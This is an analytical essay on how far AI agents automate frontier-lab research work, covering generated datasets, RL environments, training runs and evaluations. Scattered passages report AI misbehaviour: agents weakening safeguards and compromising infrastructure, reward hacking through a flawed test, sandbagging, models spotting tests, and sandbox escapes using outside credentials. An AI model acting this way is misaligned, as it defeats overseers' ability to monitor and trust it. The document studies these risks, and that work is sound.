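*Self-Instruct* (2022) is an early example of generating training data with a model. Wang and colleagues started with 175 human-written tasks and used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to generate about 52,000 instructions from them. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, describes a much more elaborate process. Owen and Bye cite the DeepSeek paper as their evidence that AI can create datasets.

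DeepSeek began by training its base model with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. The model's first-attempt score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. However, its reasoning was hard to read and often switched between languages.

The researchers therefore collected a few thousand readable worked solutions. Some came from prompting models for detailed answers and some from the first model's output, which human annotators tidied up. They trained the base model on these solutions and applied reinforcement learning again.

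The resulting model then wrote several solutions to each of many problems. Scripts kept the correct ones and discarded those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. Where a simple rule couldn't check an answer, another DeepSeek model, V3, compared it with the reference answer. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, some of them reused from V3's training data. It then trained the base model again on the whole set. One more round of reinforcement learning produced R1.

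The generated data was valuable. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba on the 800,000 examples, and the model solved 72.6% of the AIME problems. A base model of the same size trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning solved 47.0%.

Models wrote most of the reasoning in this dataset and graded part of it, but this was still component use. The researchers noticed that the reasoning was unreadable, decided that a few thousand clean examples might fix it, chose what the scripts should discard and set the order of the training steps. The paper therefore shows that models can supply the contents of a dataset, but not that an agent can decide what a dataset should contain and repair it when training goes wrong. This is a narrower claim than the one Owen and Bye attach to the paper.

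Short statements in labs' own documents also leave open how much of the work an agent did. The system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), the safety and training document Anthropic published with the model, lists data generated internally by the company among its training data sources. That description could cover data from a script that calls Claude or from an agent that planned the whole collection. Labs could make these statements much more useful by adding who wrote the prompts and who decided what to discard.

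### Building RL environments

An RL environment needs a starting state, such as a copy of a faulty program, along with an instruction, a set of tools and a grader. Models can supply any of these components. In a longer account of R1 published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek explains how it made graders for programming-competition problems whose official tests were not public. It asked an earlier model to write programs that generate test cases. It then ran human contestants' solutions on those cases, discarding tests that correct solutions failed and favouring tests that exposed incorrect ones. Bad tests from the model could do little harm, because the contestants' solutions gave DeepSeek an independent way to find them.

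NVIDIA's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills* describes how OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT 5.5, designed and built an environment in which a model has to count things in images. Codex then trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, in that environment, raising its accuracy from 25.0% to 96.9%. People set the goals, reviewed milestones and made the final decisions. NVIDIA also gave the agent written guidance on things it could not be expected to know, such as where to store checkpoints or which metrics to trust.

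This demonstration came from a company promoting its own tools, and it covers a single success. The test may also have been small, since the accuracies match 8 and 31 correct answers out of 32, though larger tests could produce the same percentages. More importantly, the model was both trained and tested on counting. The result is decent evidence that the agent built a working environment, with answers that match the images. But it does little to show that the environment would make a general-purpose model better at anything else, which is what a frontier lab wants from its training data.

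OpenAI's figures come from researchers' ordinary work and are much less favourable. The ixbt.com report on them gives agents a 29% success rate at creating training and evaluation environments without human help. Of the tasks with published rates, only writing the code that serves finished models had a lower one. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) dates the task-level estimates for monitoring and serving code to between 1 August and 18 October. If the environment figure covers the same weeks, it shows how well agents performed then but not how fast they were improving.

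TechRadar gives broader rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The infrastructure rate may correspond to the Build category of Epoch AI's task list. If it does, readers can infer little from it about data curation alone.

An agent can fail to build most environments on its own and still be close to useful, because one faulty part is enough to break an environment. Suppose an environment has five parts and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others. All five will be right about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and exactly one will be wrong another 41% of the time. A researcher who can spot and fix that part would end up with a working environment about three times out of four. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and spotting them may be the hard part, but a low rate of unaided success does not mean that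 people still build most environments by hand.

The 29% could also be too high, because some faults in training data leave no evidence for OpenAI's classifier to find until long after the agent has finished.

### An agent builds 500 coding tasks

Suppose a researcher wants to train a model to repair software and asks an agent for 500 coding tasks with tests. The agent searches public projects for old bug fixes. For each fix, it restores the bug, writes an instruction describing what the program should do, and writes tests that check the repaired behaviour.

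Automatic checks catch many of the agent's mistakes. The agent runs each test on the faulty program, where it should fail, and on the repaired one, where it should pass. This exposes missing libraries, repairs that don't work and tests that pass whatever the program does. Some tests fail only occasionally because of timing, so the agent runs the tests on the repaired program 20 times, which gives an 88% chance of catching a test that fails at random one time in ten. The agent can also have a second model try to pass the tests without fixing the bug, for instance by returning the expected values directly, and then close any loopholes it finds.

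The instruction for one task requires a function that rounds halves up, so that 2.5 becomes 3. The agent wrote the test by running the repaired program and copying its output. But that program uses Python's built-in rounding function, which rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2. The test fails on the faulty program and passes on the repaired one every time, so the task gets through all the checks even though its test contradicts its instruction.

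The trouble starts in training. Under the method that DeepSeek used for R1, the model attempts each task several times, and the training program gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (score of the attempt − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The program makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts. Fourteen follow the instruction and fail, scoring 0, and two carelessly use the built-in function and pass, scoring 1. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each careless attempt gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each attempt that followed the instruction gets about −0.4. Training therefore makes the model more likely to ignore the instruction, and each careless attempt has a large effect because there are so few of them.

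The training graph looks healthy because the model passes more and more tests. The lab may not notice the fault until the finished model ignores a user's instruction about rounding. Reading the failed attempts would have revealed it sooner, since 14 similar failures on an easy task are suspicious. An agent could also read them, provided it considers that a test it wrote might be wrong.

The checks can also distort the mix of tasks. Suppose the agent drafts 1,000 tasks, 600 from small Python libraries and 400 from large projects in other languages. Small libraries are easy to install and run, so 80% of those drafts pass the checks. Large projects need databases, special compilers and long set-up scripts, so only 5% of those drafts pass. The agent meets its target of 500 tasks, with 480 from small libraries and 20 from large projects, but the share from small Python libraries has risen from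 60% to 96%.

Each of those tasks may be good on its own. After training, the model scores better on similar tasks that the lab held out, and nobody notices a problem until the model turns out to be no better at repairing a large program. Counting the tasks by language would have warned the researcher in this case, but it would not have helped if the set were narrow in a way that no one thought to check, such as every bug being confined to a single file.

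### Checking for leaked test questions

If test questions stay in the training data, the model could memorize the answers and score higher than its abilities justify. Developers usually find these questions by searching for matching text. In its *Nature* account, DeepSeek describes removing web pages and code files that shared a run of ten tokens with a test question or its reference answer. This removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. The company acknowledged that the method cannot find reworded questions.

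Models can serve as components in a system that finds reworded test questions in training data. A search program finds passages on roughly the same subject as a test question, and a model judges whether each passage asks the same thing in other words or another language. If a model's score on one test jumped while its scores on similar tests stayed flat, an agent acting as an operator would trace the jump to a particular source, remove that source, and retrain a small model to see whether the advantage disappears.

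When agents generate training data, test content can leak into it in a new way. An agent told to raise a score on a coding test, and given access to the test, can write training examples that resemble it. A search for matching text won't find these examples if the agent hasn't copied any sentences. The agent can write them without intending to cheat, because examples close to the test are the most direct way to do what the researcher asked. Labs can reduce the risk by storing the test questions where the agent can't open them and having a separate program compare the finished dataset with the questions and return only a list of examples to delete.

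## Launching and monitoring training runs

Labs test a dataset or training method by training a model with it, so someone has to launch the training run and keep it going until it finishes. Agents are much better at monitoring runs than at launching them, even though the same person often does both jobs on the same cluster with the same files. In OpenAI's November 2026 figures, agents succeeded without human help on 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 35% of those that involved launching them.

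### What a launch involves

A researcher usually begins a launch with the configuration file from an earlier run that worked. It contains settings such as the size of the network, the number of examples in each batch, how often to save a checkpoint, and the learning rate, which controls how far the network's internal numbers (its parameters) move after each batch. The researcher changes the few settings under study, records the exact version of the training code so that a colleague's edit can't alter the experiment halfway through, and enters the data paths, which tell the program where to find each source of text.

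Next comes the compute request. The researcher asks the cluster's scheduling software for a number of chips, for a certain time and at a certain priority. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a rule for estimating how much computing a run needs:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A small experiment with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 83 hours, and eight such chips would need a little over ten.

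Before the full run, the researcher runs a short trial on a few chips and checks the starting loss. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and has learned nothing yet, it should give each token a probability of about 1/100,000, which makes the loss about 11.5. A run that starts at 3 has probably loaded an old checkpoint by mistake. The trial should also save a checkpoint and restart from it, because a run that can't restart loses all its progress the first time it crashes.

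A trial run catches many mistakes within minutes, including wrong file names and jobs that need more memory than the chips have, but it misses others. Suppose an agent has to test whether a new filter improves the mathematics in a corpus. It copies the old run's configuration, changes the data path to the newly filtered text and starts training. But the training program converts text into tokens only once and caches the result, and the cache setting still points to the old data, so the program trains on the old text. The loss falls as expected, no error appears, and the two models score about the same. The researcher concludes that the filter makes no difference and abandons it.

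A colleague who had made this mistake before would have checked the cache first. Launching a run depends on a lot of local knowledge like this, which people often don't write down.

### What monitoring involves

The training program records the loss, the size of the adjustments to the model and the number of tokens it processes per second. Other software records errors and temperatures for each chip. Whoever is monitoring the run compares these numbers with what they expected. If the speed drops while the loss looks normal, the cause may be a slow chip or a bad network connection, but a jump in the loss at normal speed is more likely to come from the data or the settings. Sometimes it is best to do nothing, because the loss recovers by itself.

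Hardware fails often on large clusters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) covers 54 days of pretraining for the largest Llama 3 model, on up to 16,384 chips. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of these stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Engineers had to do significant manual work only three times, and ordinary automation handled the rest.

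Meta had therefore automated most restarts without agents. Agents can help more when no fixed rule covers the problem, for example when the loss falls slightly too slowly or a job crashes again after every restart.

Even experts can misread a jump in the loss. *PaLM* (Chowdhery et al., 2022) reports that the loss of Google's largest PaLM model jumped about 20 times during training. Each time, the team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the jump and skipped a few hundred batches of data, and the jump didn't come back. The jumps came from the combination of those batches and a particular state of the model, because the loss didn't jump when the team trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint. An agent that applied the fix and reported bad data as the cause would have kept the run going, but it might also have led the data team to delete good text.

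### Small experiments and the main run

"Training run" can mean a quick experiment or the main run of a flagship model, which costs far more. By the rule above, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 25 million chip-hours, or about 65 days on 16,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the main run costs $50 million and the small experiment described earlier costs less than $170. A researcher can rerun a small experiment that goes wrong overnight, but eight wasted hours of the main run cost about $256,000.

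One researcher may launch several small experiments in a day, often with nobody else checking the configuration. But a lab starts very few main runs. It prepares each one for weeks, requires senior approval, and has engineers watch the run around the clock once it starts.

OpenAI's task labels, "monitoring training runs" and "launching training runs", don't specify the size of the run. The company estimated the rates from work its researchers gave to coding agents. Researchers start far more small experiments than main runs, so most of the evidence probably concerns small experiments. The rates therefore don't show that an agent could look after a main run alone four times out of five.

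### OpenAI's success rates by task

The table shows the rates OpenAI's November report gives for particular tasks. The figure for technical questions comes from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

| Task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
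| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

The launching figure presumably covers 1 August to 18 October 2026, the period EconoTimes gives for the monitoring and serving figures, because they all come from the same breakdown.

These are all estimates. The November report used an updated version of the classifier method from OpenAI's September report, as Naam notes. The sample consists of tasks researchers chose to give their agents, with no random assignment and no people doing the same tasks for comparison.

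Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between monitoring and launching. In September, OpenAI left out any point on its graph of success rates that had fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. If the November rates for monitoring and launching came from just 50 independent tasks each, the 44-point gap would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way. At that sample size, the 10-point gap between launching runs and writing serving code would have a margin of about 18 points, so we couldn't be confident which is harder.

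Reinforcement learning needs inference and serving code because the model has to write huge numbers of attempts during training. Labs often generate the attempts with a serving program and train on them with a separate training program, and the two should give every token the same probability. Suppose the serving program's probabilities are all 0.1% too high. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, the error grows to a factor of 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.7, so the training program gets a badly wrong figure for how likely the answer was. Real errors partly cancel out, but a bug can push them all in one direction. An agent that checked a few of the answers would find nothing wrong, because they would still read well.

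### Why agents may find launching harder

OpenAI calls the uneven results a "jagged frontier", but the term doesn't explain them. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The other possible reasons are inferences from how the two jobs work.

An agent monitoring a run gets plenty of feedback. A stopped run is easy to recognise, and the logs usually contain some clue about the cause. But many launch mistakes, such as the one with the cache folder, give no feedback until much later. These mistakes also compound, like faults in the parts of an RL environment. An agent that gets each of ten independent settings right 90% of the time will get all ten right in only about 35% of launches. The match with OpenAI's figure is a coincidence.

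The other rates in the table fit this explanation fairly well. A researcher can usually tell quickly whether the answer to a technical question works, but faults in an RL environment or in serving code can stay hidden for weeks.

Mistakes also do more harm in a launch. An agent that launches the wrong experiment takes chips away from other people, whereas one that misreads a graph wastes a few minutes of somebody's time, provided it isn't allowed to act on the misreading. Researchers are therefore more likely to check a launch in advance, and if they change even one number, it no longer counts as an unaided success. Some of these changes may depend on information the agent couldn't get, such as a colleague's need for half of the chips that afternoon. Part of the gap could then come from caution and missing information rather than a lack of skill.

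Labs have good reasons for such caution. EconoTimes also reports that on 20 October OpenAI described an incident in which two of its internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. These safeguards are separate from the monitoring of training-run health covered by OpenAI's success rates. But an agent that can edit a run's configuration may also be able to edit the checks around it, so a lab might reasonably give agents much broader permission to read than to edit.

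The timing of the measurements may have made launching look worse. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that provides containers (isolated spaces in which programs run) for training. OpenAI restored the service with significant new restrictions, and teams had to change how they worked. On 7 August it added more restrictions for Astra, its most capable model at the time. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to RL work on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

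The success rates cover a period that began on 1 August, in the middle of these changes. Configurations that had worked in June may have failed because of a missing permission, and researchers were moving experiments from one model to another. Both would make launching harder for people as well as agents. Monitoring would probably be affected less, since reading logs requires fewer permissions. If this explanation is right, the success rate for launching should have risen after teams got used to the new rules.

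The two groups of tasks may also differ in ways that have little to do with the jobs themselves. Launching a routine experiment often takes one command, so researchers may use an agent mainly when something about the launch is unusual. Monitoring requests probably include many runs with nothing wrong. If 79 runs out of 100 are healthy, an agent that always reports "no problems" will be right 79% of the time without finding a single fault. Another agent could find all 21 faults, raise 21 false alarms and get the same score. OpenAI could distinguish between these cases by publishing separate rates for healthy and faulty runs.

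Delayed feedback seems the most convincing of these explanations, since it also accounts for the low rates on environments and serving code. Costly mistakes explain the serving code result less well, because an agent can draft and test that code without occupying a cluster. But five percentages aren't enough to tell how much each factor contributes. A lab could also fix some of these factors without a better model, for example by writing down which settings depend on each other or having the training program print a sample of the text it is actually training on.

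### Finding the cause of a crash

A case from Anthropic shows that agents can deal with obscure settings when they get quick feedback. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude went through the running jobs and changed environment settings, which are values that programs read from the computer they run on, one at a time. It found a single debugging flag that triggered the crash, reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally take two to three days.

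Assuming an eight-hour working day, Claude was 8 to 12 times as fast. Nobody did the work separately for comparison, so this figure depends on the accuracy of the estimate. Anthropic also chose the case as an example of its most open-ended category of task, and companies are unlikely to choose failures as examples. Most of the jobs were probably small experiments or parts of larger workloads, since no lab has tens of thousands of main runs.

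The engineer's part was small but important. They knew the crashes mattered, supplied the starting material and gave Claude access to live jobs. Claude chose the method, so this was operator use, probably level 4 on Epoch AI's scale.

The problem also suited an agent unusually well. Every test had a clear result, because the job either crashed or didn't. Changing one setting at a time is slow and boring for a person, who tends to start a test, work on something else and come back an hour later. An agent can start the next test as soon as the last one finishes. The cache folder in the earlier example is also a single wrong setting, but it doesn't cause a crash, so there is no obvious reason to look for a problem.

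Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose a good next step in an investigation. The test used real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked on questions such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model had scored badly. In each session, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher took an unhelpful direction. Several Claude models were given only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which was also given the session's outcome, judged whether the proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

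Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. Anthropic stresses that it picked moments when the researcher's choice could have been better, so 64% doesn't mean that Claude is better than researchers at diagnosing faults. There were 129 moments, so the newer model beat the researcher's choice in only about 17 more of them than the older one did. The result is some evidence that the models are improving at this and that an agent could give a useful second opinion when a researcher is stuck.

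### Fewer requests for human help

OpenAI's researchers seem to be using agents for this kind of problem. The company's staff say coding agents are especially good at troubleshooting its research infrastructure. This fits the 72% success rate on technical questions, as well as the drop in posts to an internal support channel and in attendance at office hours for broken experiments.

Better infrastructure could also have reduced the need for help, and the team that ended its office hours did so to work on other improvements to its systems. But researchers were running more experiments, which should have led to more broken ones, so agents probably account for much of the drop. OpenAI's chart of the support channel counts only top-level posts per day, so it wouldn't show whether the discussions below those posts had become longer, which could happen if people now bring only their hardest problems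 to colleagues.

The people who run the cluster also learn what goes wrong from requests for help. If ten researchers ask about the same confusing setting in one week, somebody will probably change it. When agents work around such a setting instead of asking, it may stay as it is and later cause problems for another agent. One Anthropic employee wrote that small favours, such as getting a script to run, each created "a little debt, a little mutual awareness", and that asking Claude creates no debt. Labs could find some of the unreported problems by searching agents' logs for ones that recur.

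### Models that work on their own training

Labs have occasionally described models helping to train flagship models, including later versions of themselves. An early case is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025 that uses Gemini models to improve computer programs. People supply a starting program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini proposes changes, and the system tests them and builds on the best versions.

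*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes how a system of the same name improved a kernel used in training Gemini. A kernel is a small program that does one kind of calculation on a chip, in this case multiplying large tables of numbers. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide each multiplication into pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. This implies that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so no speedup to it could have saved more than that. A 1% saving on the 25-million-chip-hour run described earlier would still be worth about $500,000.

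AlphaEvolve sped up one part of Gemini's training code, in a loop that people had designed, but it didn't launch or monitor the training. Gains are much larger in Anthropic's own test, where Claude has to speed up code that trains a small model while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. A lab shouldn't expect a 52-fold gain on a main run, because its engineers have already made the obvious improvements to the code.

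OpenAI came closer to describing an agent that monitors a main run in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (February 2026). The research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for that release. Codex also tracked patterns during training, proposed fixes and built tools that let researchers compare the new model's behaviour with that of earlier models. OpenAI described the coding model as its first that was "instrumental in creating itself", and its staff used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results.

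A model becomes usable long before its training ends, so engineers can have an early version read the logs of its own ongoing training. The announcement is some of the best evidence that agents have worked on the run behind a released model, which the success rates from November can't establish. But it is a product announcement, and its description is too general to show how often Codex was wrong or how much its users had to correct it. "Helped to debug" could mean that Codex found the cause of a fault by itself, or that it plotted a graph in which an engineer saw the cause.

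MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, describes the division of labour in more detail in *MiniMax M2.7* (March 2026). A researcher on its RL team discusses an experimental idea with an agent running on an internal version of M2.7. The agent reviews earlier research, keeps track of the experiment's specification, prepares the data and launches the experiment. It then monitors the run, reads the logs, debugs failures, analyses the results, and fixes the code and tests it again. People join for important decisions and discussions. MiniMax says M2.7 can handle 30% to 50% of this workflow.

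The percentage is hard to interpret, because a share of a workflow could be a share of its steps or of the time people used to spend on them. It also describes what the model can handle, which may be more than the team lets it do. Still, MiniMax describes one agent that both launches a run and deals with what goes wrong afterwards. An agent that remembers which settings it changed has a better idea of where to look when a run fails. But if it misunderstood the experiment when it wrote the configuration, it will probably misunderstand the results in the same way.

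## Writing, running and grading evaluations

Labs use evaluations to choose between datasets, check whether a run has gone wrong and judge whether a model is ready for release, so a faulty evaluation can lead to bad decisions at every stage of the pipeline. Evaluation involves five jobs, and agents do much more of some than of others. The levels in the table use Epoch AI's scale and are rough estimates from published evidence, not ratings by the labs.

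| Job | Example | Approximate level in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to test | Choosing to measure help with household errands | 1 to 2 |
| Writing the tasks | Drafting questions, simulated users and marking schemes | 3 |
| Running the tests | Starting a test, repairing tools that fail, collecting transcripts | 3 to 4 |
| Grading the answers | Scoring each transcript against a marking scheme | 4 for the scoring, 3 for the scheme |
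| Judging what the results mean | Deciding whether a model is safe to release | 2 |

### Deciding what to test

OpenAI relied on people to choose the content of a 2026 benchmark of everyday tasks. Its staff started with surveys of how people spend their time and dropped activities such as sleeping, which AI can't help with. They then asked roughly 4,000 people what they wanted from an assistant. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, a group of about 100 users wrote the tasks and the rubrics for scoring them. OpenAI required evidence that these users knew what a good answer looked like. For instance, someone who proposed a financial planning task had to have worked with a financial adviser for several years.

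An agent could have read the same surveys and suggested a list of tasks in minutes. But it couldn't easily have found out which tasks were missing, because leaving out a task doesn't produce a bad result that would reveal the omission.

For dangerous capabilities, company policy largely determines what to test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 distinguishes between a model that can help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon and one that can help develop a new one. People set these thresholds and have revised them. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the higher threshold used to cover significant help to attackers in general, but Anthropic narrowed it to models that can stand in for scarce human experts. He considers this a weakening of the policy. It also changes what evaluators need to test, since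 how much a model helps a novice is poor evidence about whether it could replace a leading virologist.

OpenAI's researchers also credit people with most of the ideas behind its models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the post-training and safety-monitoring researchers credited people with every idea they named for two recent models. Those ideas weren't specifically about evaluations, but their account fits level 1 or 2, where an agent may make suggestions and a person decides.

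### Writing the tasks

Writing a detailed test by hand takes a lot of work. In PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark from OpenAI, agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. People wrote the marking schemes with the papers' authors. Scale AI's *OpenAI’s PaperBench* reports 8,316 separately graded outcomes, or more than 400 per paper, and describes this approach as hard to scale up.

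Models have been able to write simpler tests for years. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) used language models to generate 154 sets of test questions, on subjects such as a model's stated political views and stated desire to avoid shutdown. Crowdworkers agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels the models gave the questions.

A short question with two possible answers is much easier to write than a working environment with files, tools and a grader. In OpenAI's November 2026 figures, agents built training and evaluation environments without help only 29% of the time. That rate covers both kinds of environment, which need mostly the same parts. But an evaluation environment also has to be new to the model under test, and an agent from the same model family may tend to write problems that resemble ones in both models' training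 data.

Labs can sometimes use existing problems with known answers instead of writing tasks. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test measures how many of 1,829 software vulnerabilities, already found and published by other people, its models can find again. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives scores of 89.6% for Mythos 5.2 and 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, a difference of about 150 vulnerabilities. But some of the published descriptions may be in the training data, so a model could be remembering a vulnerability rather than finding it.

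### Running the tests

Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) that staff, short of time, used the model through Claude Code to debug its own evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, one whose goals conflict with its developer's, could use such access to influence the tests meant to measure it. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes the model as "mostly evaluated by Claude".

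An agent can distort a score without meaning to. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each of 200 tasks, and it fails 80 of them. The agent running the test sees that a few failures came from a broken network connection, so it reruns all 80. The model solves 48 of them on the second attempt, and its score rises from 60% to 84%. Rerunning failed jobs is normal practice on a cluster, so the mistake is easy to miss. The agent should have rerun only the tasks with a recorded network fault, including any that the model had passed.

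Epoch AI groups the monitoring of evaluation runs with the monitoring of training runs, where OpenAI's agents succeed 79% of the time. The skills are similar, but an evaluation can finish normally and still give the wrong score. Agents seem to be at level 4 for keeping the software working and closer to level 3 for repairs that could change the score.

Automation also affects which tests a lab keeps. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 six weeks after Opus 4.7 and skipped some of the manual tests because it had already assessed a stronger model, Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts the reasoning but would have preferred Anthropic to stay in the habit of running them. Tests that agents can run are easy to repeat for every release, while manual tests take up experts' time, so frequent releases give labs a reason to skip manual tests before automated ones.

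### Grading the answers

A program can check a number or run tests on a piece of code. Conversations and research reports need a reader, and labs often use a model because people couldn't keep up. Starace and colleagues (2025), who created PaperBench, compared model judges with expert human graders. The best judge had an F1 score of 0.83, where

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

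Precision is the share of the judge's passes that the experts also passed, and recall is the share of the experts' passes that the judge also passed. If both were 0.83, about one in six of the judge's passes would be wrong. Random errors would largely cancel out over 400 outcomes, but errors would add up if the judge were consistently too lenient, for example towards code that looks complete but doesn't run.

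Epoch AI's scale fits grading poorly. A model judge is a component if people wrote every criterion, even if it looks like level 5 because it scores thousands of outcomes unsupervised. Labs now also use models to grade records of their staff's work. For example, OpenAI uses a classifier on agent sessions, and Anthropic uses Claude's ratings for its automation index.

Models also check whether other evaluations worked. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's account of a search for refusals and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, including tests of two partly trained versions of the model, and had a model grade them.

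If a check like this found no sandbagging, the true rate would probably be below 0.3%, because three divided by the sample size gives an approximate 95% upper limit. This assumes that the grader recognises every case. If it recognises only half, the limit rises to 0.6%. If the model sandbags in a way that the grader can't recognise, a larger sample doesn't help. Mowshowitz doubts that a very capable model would keep revealing plans to sandbag in its visible reasoning.

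### An automated audit, step by step

An automated behavioural audit uses models to write the test, conduct it and grade it. Anthropic released one such tool, Bloom, as open-source software in December 2025. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model favours itself when it has to choose between AI products:

1. The researcher describes the behaviour and can add example transcripts. An agent reads them and writes an explanation of what counts as favouring itself and why it matters.
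2. An agent invents scenarios. In one, a company might ask the model to choose between five AI systems, one of them the model itself, on the basis of their prices and test results. Each scenario specifies the user, the instructions and any tools.
3. An agent plays the user and makes up the tools' output, while the model under test responds. The agent can change its approach as the conversation develops.
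4. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. Another model reads the results together and writes a report.

Bloom then calculates the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

Gupta and colleagues, who developed Bloom, labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most with the human scores, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The correlation is 1 if the judge and the people rank the transcripts in the same order and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval around 0.86 is roughly 0.74 to 0.93, so Opus 4.1 may not be much better than Sonnet 4.5 at matching human scores.

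The correlation also doesn't show whether the elicitation rate is right. Suppose people give five transcripts scores of 8, 8, 7, 5 and 3, and the judge scores each one two points lower. The order is the same, so the correlation is 1, but the elicitation rate is 60% on the human scores and zero on the judge's. Such audits are therefore more trustworthy for comparing two models than for measuring how often one of them misbehaves.

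The developers also tested Bloom on ten models, each trained to have an odd habit, and it distinguished nine of them from ordinary Claude. An agent does almost everything between the researcher's description and the final report, so this part of evaluation is at about level 4.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 relies on a similar audit, in which one model runs simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and another scores the transcripts. The conversations have to be believable, because a model may behave better than usual when it identifies a conversation as a possible test. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, flagged conversations as possible tests more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

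The same models did well in a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated space that a model isn't supposed to leave. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Suspicion of being tested probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. If Mythos 5.2 had suspected a test in half of the scenarios and always behaved well in those, its rate in the other half would have been 6.2%, still far below 39%. Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often and had almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2, 3.3%.

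### Errors that the model and its grader share

Bloom's best judge was a Claude model, and Anthropic mostly needs to audit Claude models. A judge from the same family as the model under test was probably trained on much of the same data, so it may make the same factual errors.

Suppose a model gets 10% of the answers on a test wrong, and no grader ever marks a correct answer wrong. An unrelated grader that misses one wrong answer in ten would give the model 91%. A grader that shares 60% of the model's mistakes would give it at least 96%. Running that grader again or asking another copy of it wouldn't expose the problem.

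Different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer were especially likely to share mistakes.

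Models also tend to score their own writing too highly. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own text favoured it more strongly.

Shared errors matter even more when a lab uses the grader's scores in reinforcement learning, because training then rewards any mistake the grader accepts. A mistake that affected 2% of answers at the start could become common while the score kept rising.

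A model can recognize some of the faults of its own family. In the experiments behind AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents' own AI reviews found many of the flaws that human experts later raised, although the agents failed to fix them. The danger is greatest for mistakes that neither the model nor its grader recognizes, and a lab can't use that grader to count them.

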